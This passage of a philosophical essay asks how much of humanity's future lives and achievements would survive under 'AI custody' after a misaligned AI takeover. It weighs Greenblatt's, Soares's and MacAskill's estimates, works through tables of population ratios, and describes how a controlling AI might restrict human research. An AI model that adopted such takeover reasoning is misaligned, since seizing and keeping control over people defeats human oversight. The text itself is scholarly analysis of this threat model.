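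Narrow perfectionism has trouble with the most extreme kind of decline. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, a traveller to the year 802,701 finds that people have evolved into the Eloi, who are small in both body and intellect. The Eloi are not failing to realize their nature, because their nature has changed. The theory therefore seems to imply that the loss of all our higher faculties by natural selection would not be regrettable, which Mogensen finds hard to believe. Parfit's list of ideal goods avoids the difficulty, since the Eloi have no science whatever their nature may be. (The list also leaves it open whether the scientists must be human, which matters if machines make discoveries.)

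Mogensen suggests that justice, unlike excellence, may be good only as the absence of injustice. If so, people would achieve it most completely by having no more descendants, and a just world-wide community would be no better, as far as justice goes, than an empty planet. One reply is that Parfit wrote of achievements in the *struggle* for such a community. The abolition of slavery was an achievement, and nobody on an empty planet can achieve anything. An awkward consequence of this reply is that such achievements depend on earlier injustice, since slavery had to exist before anyone could abolish it.

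### Whether the view is elitist

Many people will object that a view which values the highest achievements most gives too little weight to everybody else. Hurka (2007), in *Nietzsche*, calls the maximax view antiegalitarian. On that view, only the achievements of the best few count. Parfit criticized a similar view about well-being, which he called the Elitist View. On one version, a far greater gain to malnourished African children could not make up for a loss that took some Europeans below a "Blissful Level". He found this hard to believe, and in 1986 he called the Elitist View morally monstrous.

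Parfit answered that perfectionism gives special importance to the best things in life, not to the best-off people, so it does not matter who hears Mozart. He imagined a huge population in which each person had one of the best experiences once in a lifetime and muzak and potatoes the rest of the time. Although nobody in this population was privileged, he found it less repugnant than a world in which those experiences had vanished. This answers only part of the objection, because the perfectionist must still sometimes refuse a large benefit to badly off people when providing it would mean losing Mozart's music, and those people could reasonably complain.

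Perfectionists can also choose different goods. In the encyclopedia entry *Perfectionism*, Hurka (2021) concedes that some versions have been anti-egalitarian or illiberal, but says that others have favoured material equality and individual freedom. If self-direction is one of the excellences, for example, perfectionists have a reason to protect everyone's liberty. Some inequality may still remain. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2014) thinks it plausible that the duty to develop one's talents is stronger for a Bach or an Einstein than for the rest of us, even ignoring what others gain from their work.

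The charge of elitism does little to weaken the claim that extinction would be bad, because extinction would end the achievements of the gifted and also take everything from everyone else. The charge has more force when we compare ways of surviving. On maximax, a future with one unsurpassed genius and billions of miserable people would be better than a future of happy, moderately accomplished people.

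### Whether the highest peaks are behind us

Maximax ranks histories by their highest achievements. If nobody would ever surpass Shakespeare or Bach, extinction would be no loss to the arts on this view. Mogensen mentions the question of whether anyone will surpass them only to set it aside, but people who accept maximax need an answer.

A simple calculation suggests that the greatest work is probably still to come. Suppose again that 100 billion people have lived so far, and that everyone who ever lives has the same chance of producing the greatest work. If 10¹⁶ people are still to come, the chance that the greatest work already exists is about one in 100,000. At eight billion lives a century, the next 100 billion people would be born over 1,250 years, and there would be an even chance that one of them surpassed everything before. After 12,500 years the chance would be about 91 percent,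 which fits Parfit's prediction. The rest of the billion years would add little to the odds.

The assumption of equal chances could be wrong in either direction. Most people in the past had no schooling and little leisure, so their descendants may have better chances. But early artists had opportunities that are now gone, such as inventing the novel. If being first is part of greatness, as the single-peak principle implies, later artists have worse odds of achieving it.

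Whether the greatest scientific achievements are still to come depends on what we count. If we count the state of human knowledge, the peak is almost certainly ahead, since physics students today know a great deal that Newton did not. If we count feats of discovery, Newton's may go unsurpassed for a long time. It is easiest to argue that the best is still to come in moral progress, because there has never been a wholly just worldwide community.

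People who value the arts could also give up maximax. A new masterpiece can make history better even if it is not as good as Bach, provided we sum the value of achievements, or accept Hurka's view and further work still adds value. Averaging would make their problem worse, because if Bach's age was the peak of music, every later age has lowered the average. Judged by music alone, the best time for humanity to die out may then have been about 1750.

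## How many future lives AI custody would save

AI custody can save future lives only if people survive the takeover that begins it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that some probably would. He assumes that misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that go egregiously against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. In that case, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent and the share of people then alive who would die, averaged over all possible outcomes, at about 50 percent.

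### Why keeping people alive might be cheap

Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if the AI systems gave human survival no weight and had no outside incentive to protect it. The deaths would probably be a side effect of industrial expansion, which at full speed might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials.

But the machines would have to give up very little to spare people. They could expand until they were able to build shelters, then pause while they moved people in. Greenblatt thinks this would delay them by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. If they don't mind waiting and will go on to use the resources of other galaxies, he estimates that they would give up well under one billionth of everything they will eventually reach. Very slight concern for humans could therefore be enough to save them.

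He thinks such concern is about 85 percent likely. It might be a preference left over from training, or the AI systems might expect something in return. For example, aliens they met later might trade for living humans, or the systems might strike bargains with distant civilizations that they could never contact but whose choices they could predict. He gives a 20 percent chance that slight concern would not help, because the systems were impatient, were racing one another, or never got round to acting on it. This leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or roughly a 70 percent chance that slight concern exists and is enough.

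After some adjustments, industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of his extinction estimate. Another 4 come from systems whose goals include killing people or changing them beyond recognition, and about 5 come from the takeover itself, because killing everyone might make the takeover easier. In the remaining three quarters of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent.

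All of these inputs are judgments rather than measurements. Greenblatt calls *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* "pretty low-effort", and when a forum's editors featured it, he regretted that they had nothing better on the topic to feature. In a later comment under the notes, he said he had become a bit less optimistic. He had earlier put the chance that industrial expansion would kill "a high fraction" of people at 25 percent, and he now gave a 35 percent chance that it would kill more than half of humanity or do something similarly bad to them.

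### Whether slight concern would be enough

One commenter objected that even if an AI system cared slightly about humans, it would not follow that it would give them a slight share of its resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of her fruit budget on apples. An AI system that cared a little about humans and much more about other things might likewise devote all its resources to the other things. Even if preserving the Earth meant giving up only a billionth of the reachable galaxies, that could still be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars.

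Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent gives up a small fraction of what it has, however rich it becomes. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that this reluctance may be a quirk of human minds that a superintelligence is especially unlikely to share.

Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, also replied. He expected training to distort any weak preferences an AI had about humans, so that something other than the people now alive would probably satisfy those preferences best. He was sceptical that AI systems would keep copies of us to sell to aliens, and thought most versions of that story include a step that most people would call death. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement,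 he and Yudkowsky argue that AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount". A reader of Greenblatt's notes on the Redwood site put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

The critics mostly accept that AI systems would give up very little by letting humans survive. In an earlier exchange under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter estimated the extra resources that an AI system could gain by killing humans at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The commenter still thought billions of deaths about 50 percent likely. The estimate shows only that AI systems could keep us alive with little loss to themselves. Whether they would choose to depends on preferences that nobody has yet been able to observe in a system that powerful.

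Estimates from 2026 are just as far apart. Commenting on Michelle Hutchinson's forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that the human species continues past 2100 is more than 50 percent and perhaps 80 percent or more. He estimated that sustaining all of current civilization takes about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so he thought some humans would survive if a tiny fraction of AI systems had any reason to keep them, such as nostalgia, a promise made during the takeover, or a wish to run experiments. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, found the arguments that disempowerment would most likely lead to extinction quite compelling.

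Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if it is built without more robust alignment, and quotes him as saying that "most people could die" if that happens.

### Why these estimates do not settle the question

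Whether a takeover kills 5 percent or 95 percent of people alive today matters enormously to them, but it makes much less difference to the reason from lives. The survivors' descendants might fill the planet again, as they might after Parfit's 99 percent war, and four billion deaths are less than a millionth of 10¹⁶ lives.

The extinction estimates are more relevant, but their time limits are far too short. Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if everyone dies within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Suppose a population of one billion lived in custody for 400 years and then died out. Humanity would have survived by his definition, but those 400 years would contain only four billion lives, less than a millionth of the total. MacAskill's cutoff is even earlier, at 2100.

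Greenblatt also leaves out cases in which people make an informed choice to come to an end, which makes sense if we are asking what AI systems might do to us. But Sidgwick's universal refusal to have children could be such a choice, and a utilitarian would count the same number of lost lives whoever made the decision.

Another commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a question closer to Sidgwick's, distinguishing a sudden, early death for everyone within a century from a future in which vastly fewer people are born and thrive over the next 500 years or more. Sudden death would also prevent those births, but births could dwindle without a massacre, and the commenter thought the loss of births much more likely than the massacre. The number of lives custody would save depends on what happens after the takeover, which none of these writers quantifies.

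### The forms custody could take

The number of good lives under AI custody depends on how many people are alive at once, how long custody lasts, how good life is, and whether people may have children. These factors can vary almost independently. A few thousand people might live very well in a reserve for a billion years, or eight billion might live comfortably for one last generation.

A lack of resources need not keep the population small. In Greenblatt's account, keeping people alive would mainly require AI systems to accept a delay at the beginning, while they build shelters or avoid wrecking the oceans. After a few decades, letting humans have an entire star would take far less than one part in 10²⁰ of patient AI systems' resources. Once they had accepted the delay, they could let the population grow and last while giving up almost nothing more.

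However, they might have no reason to do so. Keeping only some humans would satisfy most of the motives on MacAskill's list. Soares thought that a rogue superintelligence would at best reduce humanity to "something like zoo animals", and Greenblatt agrees that the future would probably be much less good even if people survived. One commenter suggested that an imitation could satisfy even an AI system's preference for living humans, much as a plush toy can stand in for a pet.

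Whether AI systems would let people have children depends partly on what the systems care about. The reader on the Redwood site imagined a system that counts each killing as a small loss and a star in human hands as nearly worthless. Such a system would spare all eight billion of us but give us only what we needed to stay alive. It would have no reason to allow births, since preventing a birth kills nobody. A system that cared about what people want would probably act differently, because many people want children. Greenblatt thinks it reasonably plausible that AI systems would respect existing people's preferences in this way, but the argument that sparing us would take few resources applies equally to a system that merely disliked killing.

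Opinions about the quality of life under AI control range from excellent to worse than death. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a mild custody near the top of that range, arguing that a superintelligence that keeps humanity at all has no reason to do it badly. MacAskill thinks that in most cases of disempowerment people would in general "feel pretty fine with it". But Greenblatt also mentions that AI systems might threaten or harm people to influence some other power, which could make life worse than death. Shelters on a ruined planet might be comfortable or miserable, and the fact that they would be cheap doesn't show which.

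Custody could also mean uploading, in which AI systems scan people's brains and run the resulting minds on computers. Greenblatt thinks this might take a trillionth of the resources or less. He counts uploading as survival if the person consents or would be fine with it on reflection, and as death otherwise. For a utilitarian, consent matters less than whether the upload runs, because an upload in storage has no experiences. Greenblatt agrees that an upload that never restarts is as good as dead.

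### The calculation for a future on Earth

Suppose that free humanity would stay on Earth and live Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, a billion at a time for a billion years, each with a welfare of 1. On the total view, the share of the loss that custody avoids is then

(custodial population ÷ free population) × (duration of custody ÷ duration of free survival) × (custodial welfare ÷ free welfare)

provided that people live equally long in both. Because the three ratios multiply, a very small value for any one of them makes the whole share small. If custody allows no births, its duration is at most what remains of the lives already under way.

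The table shows this calculation for seven invented cases. In the last column, free humanity settles space instead of staying on Earth, and the number of future lives is Bostrom's lower bound of 10³² for biological humans.

| Form of custody | People at a time | Duration | Welfare per life | Share, if free humanity stays on Earth | Share, if free humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
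| Humanity keeps the Earth | 1 billion | 1 billion years | 1 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| The same, but with worse lives | 1 billion | 1 billion years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| A large reserve | 1 million | 1 billion years | 1 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Humanity keeps the Earth, then dies out | 1 billion | 1 million years | 1 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Shelters | 10,000 | 1 billion years | 0.5 | 0.000005 | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| A last generation without children | 8 billion, falling to none | About a century | 1 | Under 0.000001 | Under 10⁻²² |
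| A slightly miserable world | 1 billion | 1 billion years | −0.1 | −0.1 | −10⁻¹⁷ |

We can also read a share as a chance in a gamble. A utilitarian who maximizes expected happiness would think the large reserve exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of free survival on Earth and extinction otherwise. She would choose a gamble with a two-in-a-thousand chance over the reserve, even though it would almost certainly end in extinction.

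The last generation avoids less of the loss than the shelters do, though many people would probably find it less terrible than most of the other cases. In the last generation, nobody dies early and eight billion people live out good lives, while the shelters hold ten thousand people at a time, who live half as well. But the table measures only future happiness, and because the people in the shelters have children, the happiness of all their generations eventually adds up to far more.

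Uploads complicate this comparison because they might never age. If all eight billion people now alive became uploads and ran happily for a billion years, nobody new would be born, but there would be eight times as many years of happy life as in the Earth-bound future. Utilitarians count happiness, not births, so if the uploads really were conscious and each year was as good as an ordinary one, the share would be about 8. Custody without children is therefore a nearly total loss only if people still die of old age. (The comparison is a little unfair, since free people could upload themselves too.)

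Other theories of population give quite different shares. In the earlier example, 100 billion people have lived at an average level of 8, and free survival would add 10¹⁶ lives at level 10. A reserve of a million people at level 10 has a share of only 0.001 on the total view, but about 0.99 on the average view, because a thousandth as many people raise the average almost as much. If a billion people lived at level 5 instead, the total view would give a share of 0.5. A critical-level view with the level at 4 would give one sixth, since each life would be 1 above the critical level, compared with 6 under free survival. The average view would give −1.5, because these lives would lower the average from 8 to about 5. The average view therefore favours the small reserve with better lives, while the total view favours the larger population.

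### If free humanity would have settled space

The last column of the table is close to zero in every row. Even if AI systems left the whole Earth to a billion happy people for a billion years, custody would avoid only one part in 10¹⁶ of the loss. If free humanity would instead have filled space with minds running on computers, Bostrom's bound is 10⁵² lives, and every share in the column falls by another factor of 10²⁰.

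Custody is as good as before in absolute terms, and seems poor only compared with what free humanity might have had. With 10³² lives at stake, a one-in-a-thousand-trillion chance of free survival would be worth ten times as much as the best Earth-bound custody.

Letting people leave the Earth would save only a small share of the possible future lives unless the AI systems were generous with resources. If the number of good lives is proportional to resources, the share saved equals the fraction of resources that humanity gets. A billionth of the resources would support 10²³ biological lives, ten million times as many as the Earth-bound future, but still only a billionth of the possible lives. The argument that humans will survive because keeping them alive would take so few resources therefore also implies that their survival would save almost none of the lives that the available resources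 could support.

Greenblatt and Soares disagree about whether people would survive an AI takeover, but agree about how bad it would be for the long-term future. If free humanity would have settled space, which of them is right about survival makes almost no difference to the share of future lives saved. That share is 0 if extinction is certain, and 10⁻¹⁶ if people are certain to survive in the best Earth-bound custody.

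On the total view, then, custody saves most of the lives that extinction would destroy only if it supports many good lives for a long time, and only if free humanity would have stayed on Earth. Free humanity might never leave, but if there were a 1 percent chance of 10³² lives and a 99 percent chance of 10¹⁶, the expected number would still be 10³⁰. Earth-bound custody would save at best 10⁻¹⁴ of that number. To conclude that custody would save a large share, a utilitarian must either be almost certain that free humanity would not settle space or refuse to let such small chances of such large numbers decide the matter.

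The AI systems might also fill space with happy minds of their own. MacAskill expects that AI would spread through space in essentially all cases where it disempowers humanity. Counting those minds could change every number in the last column, but they would not be human lives saved by custody.

### When custody could contain more good lives than freedom

Suppose that a billion people would have lived in freedom, but AI systems instead kept 100 billion people on or near the Earth, each with a tenth of a free person's welfare. Total happiness would be ten times as great, so the share would be 10. At MacAskill's rate, supporting 100 billion people at today's level would take only about one part in 800 billion of the solar system's resources. On the total view, this custody would be far better than freedom, although everyone in it would be much worse off than a free person, which makes it a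 version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

A custodial population need not be crowded or drab to contain more future lives than free humanity, because free humanity might die out or shrink. In the earlier case of a 1 percent risk of extinction every century, free people have about 10¹¹ expected lives. If AI systems removed that risk and kept a billion people equally happy for a billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives, a share of 100,000. Even the reserve of a million people would have a share of 100. Custody with a steady billion people would also contain over 600,000 times as many future lives as the free population in the earlier example that shrinks by half a percent a year.

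These results assume that custody is safer than freedom, which is far from obvious. AI systems could fight one another or change their minds about keeping people, and a population without power could do nothing about either. If the risk of extinction in custody were also 1 percent a century, a billion people would have a share of 1 and the reserve's share would return to 0.001. The results also assume that AI systems would keep births up, but a slight aversion to killing would not give them a reason to do so.

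Someone who finds it absurd that custody could be better than freedom might reply that people want to govern themselves. A utilitarian can count the loss of self-government as a harm if powerlessness makes people unhappy, or if well-being includes having one's desires satisfied. But a utilitarian who counts only happiness would find no harm in that loss if the people in custody were content.

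## Whether human science, art and moral progress could continue under AI custody

People who value ideal goods, such as science, art and moral progress, care less about how many people live in AI custody than about what those people could do. The number matters to them only insofar as science and the arts need enough people to carry them on. An AI might forbid people to pursue an ideal good, let them pursue it freely but always get there first, or leave them alone. Custody may affect each good differently, and might ruin one while hardly harming another.

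### Research that an AI would have reason to forbid

An AI that means to stay in control has a reason to forbid any research that could end its control. The most obvious field is computing, because people with enough computing power might build a rival AI. But a ban on serious computing would also hold back genetics, astronomy and climate science, which all depend on large computers. The AI would have reason to restrict other fields too. Mathematicians can study learning algorithms with a pencil, biologists might find ways to make people more intelligent, and cryptographers might find ways for people to plot in secret.

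The ban might still be mild in practice. People who discuss such scenarios online have imagined small drones that watch each person, and controls inside every computer, that would leave everyone free to do nearly anything else. Others object that, given long enough, some prodigy might work out in his head how to build an AI and then run it somewhere the drones had overlooked. The length of custody matters. Suppose permitted research has a one-in-a-million chance per century of producing a real threat. An AI planning for one century could ignore this, but over the ten million centuries of Parfit's billion years it should expect about ten threats. It might therefore forbid much that looks harmless today.

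How much people could threaten an AI also depends on how far ahead it is. An AI with the resources of a whole galaxy could probably let people on Earth study whatever they liked, since no rival they built could threaten it. But it would also have been able to answer most scientific questions long before they did. A weaker AI would leave people more to discover first, but would have more reason to restrict their research. Human science could go on much as before only if the AI was too strong for people to threaten and had left many questions unanswered, perhaps because the answers were of no use to it.

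### Whether it matters who finds a proof first

If AI systems reach most results first, the single-peak principle treats the human discoveries that follow as repetitions worth little. Suppose the first discovery of a result is worth 100 and a second, independent discovery is worth 10. If people in custody found everything that free people would have found, but always second, the share of the loss avoided, measured by total value, would be 0.1, even though they had done the same work. The principle does not specify how much a second discovery is worth, so the share could be much lower.

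It is also unclear whether an AI's proof should count as the first. Mogensen notes that Hurka's narrow perfectionism treats the good as relative to a species, so it seems natural to add up achievements within each species before comparing across them. On this approach, the first human to prove a theorem would still count as first even if an AI had already proved it. Similarly, if a drone had landed on the summit of Everest in 1950, we would still say that Hillary and Tenzing made the first ascent in 1953. The comparison is weaker for science, however, because an ascent has to be made by a climber, whereas part of the point of a proof is to establish that the theorem is true, which needs doing only once.

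On Gwen Bradford's account in *Achievement* (2015), being first matters much less. An achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the process competently causes. A task is difficult for someone if it takes them at least a certain amount of effort, so a proof that takes an AI a second can still be difficult for a good mathematician, who might take ten years over it. The competence condition rules out luck. An archer who shoots badly and hits the bull's-eye only because a gust of wind carries the arrow there has achieved very little. Bradford also requires "the right sort of understanding about the final product" (quoted in Epoché Magazine's *How to Drive a Car*). She thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise the will together with the capacity to reason.

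None of these conditions requires being first. If a mathematician in custody proves a theorem unaided, she has made the effort and understands the result, so her achievement is no smaller because an older proof exists in a file she never opened. If she asked the AI for the proof and copied it out, she would have made little effort and would not have brought the result about, though she could still achieve something by struggling to understand it. On Bradford's account, then, the danger to human science is that AI systems make the work too easy, rather than that they get results first, as on the single-peak principle.

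Taken alone, though, her account oddly implies that a civilization could achieve as much by burning its libraries every century and rediscovering calculus each time as by keeping its books and moving on to new problems. It might do as much difficult and competent work either way. People who value scientific progress would think the burning a disaster, because they want later science to go further than earlier science. Scientists in AI custody could still make progress in one sense, since their discoveries would add to human knowledge even if the AI already knew everything they found.

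### Go and chess after the machines took the lead

The board game Go provides some evidence of how people respond when machines overtake them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, who later said the match "made me question human creativity". Shin et al. (2023) found that after superhuman programs arrived, professionals more often played moves nobody had played before, and that these moves became associated with better decisions.

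The newest study finds that professionals also play more complicated games. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, treat each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas, and use the Go engine KataGo to estimate how strongly the fate of each depends on the others. Their measure, strategic tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the network. It is high when many unsettled fights affect one another, so one move can change several of them. They added up average tension over the first 200 moves, using about 150 professional games for each four-year period since 1980. This total was roughly flat until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled well above its old level.

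Cerioli and colleagues conclude that Go professionals learned from machines to leave more fights unresolved. General improvement does not explain the change, because stronger amateurs play games with less tension than weaker ones. But the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo, when no program could yet beat a top professional, so superhuman play cannot fully explain it. Playing more complex games also does not necessarily mean mastering them. In balanced positions, human error rates climb through the late middlegame as the fights pile up, while engines' error rates seem to stay low.

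The best human Go players are still weaker than the best programs, but perhaps not hopelessly so. In 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points at the start. He lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviews the Go teacher Nate Morse about the match. Morse says that professionals win only about a tenth of their casual games against another strong program at the same handicap, and that the organizers had turned down some of KataGo's features. In the second game Shin got through a very complicated corner without error because he had memorized KataGo's answers. Memorizing them takes a lot of effort, so Bradford could still call this an achievement, but much of the understanding behind the moves came from the machine.

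In chess, the evidence of improvement is less direct. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million tournament games. The share of draws rose from about 24 percent before the pandemic to about 28 percent afterwards, and a much stronger free engine came out in between, in September 2020. Draws are more common between strong players, and players rated 2000 after the change drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it. For a rating of 1700, the earlier equivalent was 1906. Ratings hardly moved, but they only compare players with one another, so they stay the same if everyone improves together. Ben-Moshe and Genesove did not observe the moves or who used an engine, and the pandemic interrupted play at the same time, so the link to engines is an inference.

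Other evidence is less encouraging. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train every day by copying AI's moves instead of developing their own style, and reports that Shin matches the AI's choice more than 37 percent of the time. In a survey of chess experts for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 percent agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles less distinct, though all the experts surveyed thought that surprise and variability remain crucial when humans play each other. Chess players have improved, but Anicker's *When machines take over* (2025), which studied 271 hours of commentary on the leading tournaments, argues that engines have monopolized authority over what counts as good play.

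Games may also be the most favourable case. A chess tournament is a contest between people, so it still has a point when a machine can beat them all, just as people still run races although cars are faster. Scientists, however, are trying to find something out, and a discovery is worth much less to them if someone has already made it.

### Mathematicians and biologists in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich,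 who wrote that a human who had proved one of the results, related to the Riemann hypothesis, would get "an instant Fields Medal".

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, about half of the results were published without full verification. Even so, Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, suggested that the release had wiped out the whole research programmes of some early-career mathematicians, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

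On Bradford's account, these mathematicians could still achieve something by proving the theorems unaided, without reading the manuscripts. But universities do not usually award doctorates or jobs for proving known theorems, so few people would spend years doing it. To keep human mathematics going, an AI could pay people to rediscover results, though it might be harder to make them want to.

Human mathematicians may still have work to do, however, in understanding the proofs that machines produce. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician who tried to read one of the papers said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin because it was unintelligible. If a machine proves a theorem in a way that nobody can follow, people can still be the first to understand why it is true, and they may find new methods along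 the way. They would have this work only as long as machines were bad at explaining their proofs.

The other case shows how hard it can be to say who made a discovery first. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model, Claude, had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic says this would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed short, repeating stretches of DNA beside one of these genes, an arrangement that resembles the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR gene editing. Nobody has yet established what the system does, and outside scientists consulted for Scripps News' *Anthropic’s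 ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* considered the work early and incremental.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had not published its findings but had shared drafts and key results with Claude, which it used for coding and writing. Mestre suspects that his work may have guided the AI. Anthropic denies that it trained Claude on users' conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used his results.

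If Mestre is right about the dates, the humans made the discovery first and the machine repeated it. Under the single-peak principle, most of the credit would then go to the Copenhagen researchers, while on Bradford's account the four years of difficult work would deserve credit whoever came first. But Mestre also says that Claude completely changed how he does science. When people work this closely with an AI, it becomes hard to tell which discoveries they made unaided, and the same doubt could apply to nearly everything they discovered under AI custody.

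None of these people lives in anything like custody. Tournament organizers can ban engines from the playing hall. Pressure from mathematicians led OpenAI to help set up an independent group to advise it, and Mestre is moving his projects to other companies' models. Each group has lost its lead in only one pursuit, and its members can take up another, whereas people in custody might be behind in everything. The evidence covers only ten years in Go and a few weeks in mathematics, and it comes from machines that people own and can study. Anyone can download KataGo, but an AI in control might not share what it knew. No engine has ever stopped anyone from studying chess, so we can learn something from these cases about how people respond when machines overtake them, but almost nothing about what would happen if machines forbade their work.

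### Art, where there is no single answer to reach

Once someone has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it. Art is rarely like this. If an AI wrote a magnificent string quartet, a human composer's next quartet would still be a different piece of music, so the single-peak principle would not count it as a repetition. An AI might write so many quartets that one happened to be close to hers, but the number of possible quartets is enormous. Even if we ignore rhythm and harmony and allow only twelve pitches, there are more than 10⁵³ possible melodies of fifty notes. Most of them are worthless, though, and the good ones may be more alike than we would expect from that number.

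Being surpassed matters more under the maximax rule. If AI works count and are better than anything a human could make, human art can never again raise the highest score. AI works make no difference if only human works count, though whether AI achievements should count is a separate question. Under any rule that gives value to lesser works, a good human quartet still adds to the total.

A controlling AI also has less reason to forbid art than to forbid computer science. It might suppress songs that stirred people to revolt, but only if a revolt could hurt it. Artists have often done great work with very little power. Bach spent his career working for princes, dukes and town councils, and one duke locked him up for nearly a month for insisting on leaving his post. Unlike people in custody, he could hope for a better employer, but composers probably don't need that hope to write good music.

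Custody threatens art less directly, through its audience and its makers. If AI systems gave each listener an endless supply of music to suit their taste, human composers might have no audience. Artists who learned from the same machines might also become more alike, as 60 percent of the chess experts thought players had. And people who live comfortably may stop making the effort. Mogensen mentions Pixar's *WALL-E* as an extreme version of this fear. In the film, machines have looked after humans aboard a spaceship for centuries, and the passengers lie on floating chairs watching screens. But free people with the same machines might become just as passive, so we cannot blame this danger on custody alone.

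Of the three ideal goods, art therefore seems the least likely to be disrupted by AI custody. It is harder to predict whether artists would surpass earlier work, but that would also be hard to predict if humans remained free.

### Moral progress under a ruler

People in custody could make some progress towards Parfit's wholly just world-wide community. They could treat each other and animals better, reform their schools and prisons, and work on the moral problems Parfit left unsolved. They might even persuade the AI to improve the terms of custody. People can make moral progress by changing the minds of those who rule them, as British women did when they won the vote from a Parliament they had no part in electing.

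However, the vote gave women a share of power. No concession under AI custody could give humanity such a share, because custody would end if people gained a decisive say over their future. If a wholly just community must govern itself, people in custody could come closer to one but never achieve it. Someone could reply, following Plato, that rule by the wise can be just even if the ruled have no say. A community in custody with fair laws might then be just, although humans would not have made it so.

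An AI that enforced peace and equality could end war, slavery and extreme poverty, which humans have failed to do in several thousand years. Anyone who cares about the victims should think this an enormous gain. But it adds much less than it seems to to the case for saving humanity for the sake of its achievements. If justice is good only as the absence of injustice, as Mogensen suggests it may be, enforcing it gives us no reason to prefer custody to extinction, because extinction would also end injustice.

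If a just community is good in a more positive way, enforced justice would make AI custody better than an empty planet. But the people under custody would have achieved little, because on Bradford's account people achieve only what they bring about themselves. A man who would steal if a drone were not watching him has not become honest, and a society of such men has not abolished theft in the way other societies abolished slavery. Parfit's second group might welcome the peace, as most people would, without regarding it as the moral progress they feared extinction would prevent.

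AI systems might also overtake people in ethics, where Parfit expected the most progress. If an AI announced the unified moral theory he had hoped for, people might come to defer to the AI, as chess players defer to engines. Chess players can check an engine's advice against the results of games, but ethics has no comparable test, so people in custody would find it hard to tell whether a verdict was true or merely suited the AI. If they worked through the arguments and saw for themselves that the theory was right, that would be a genuine intellectual achievement, even though the AI had found the theory first.

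### Scoring custody by its achievements

The value of what remains depends heavily on how we add it up, as an invented example shows. Suppose humanity has had 50 centuries of recorded achievement, averaging a score of 40 per century with a peak of 100. Free survival would add 1,000 centuries with an average of 100 and a peak of 200. Custody would add 1,000 centuries that all score 10.

| Rule | Extinction now | Custody | Free survival | Share of the loss avoided |
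|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximax | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Sum | 2,000 | 12,000 | 102,000 | 0.1 |
| Average per century | 40 | 11.4 | 97.1 | −0.5 |

On maximax, custody is as bad as extinction, because no achievement under it comes near the old peak. On the sum, it saves a tenth of what extinction would destroy. On the average, it is worse than extinction, because a thousand centuries of low achievement pull the average below that of the fifty centuries before them. Longer custody would widen these differences. If it lasted 10,000 centuries at the same level, its share on the sum would be 1, making it as good as free survival, while on the average it would still rank below extinction, at about −0.52.

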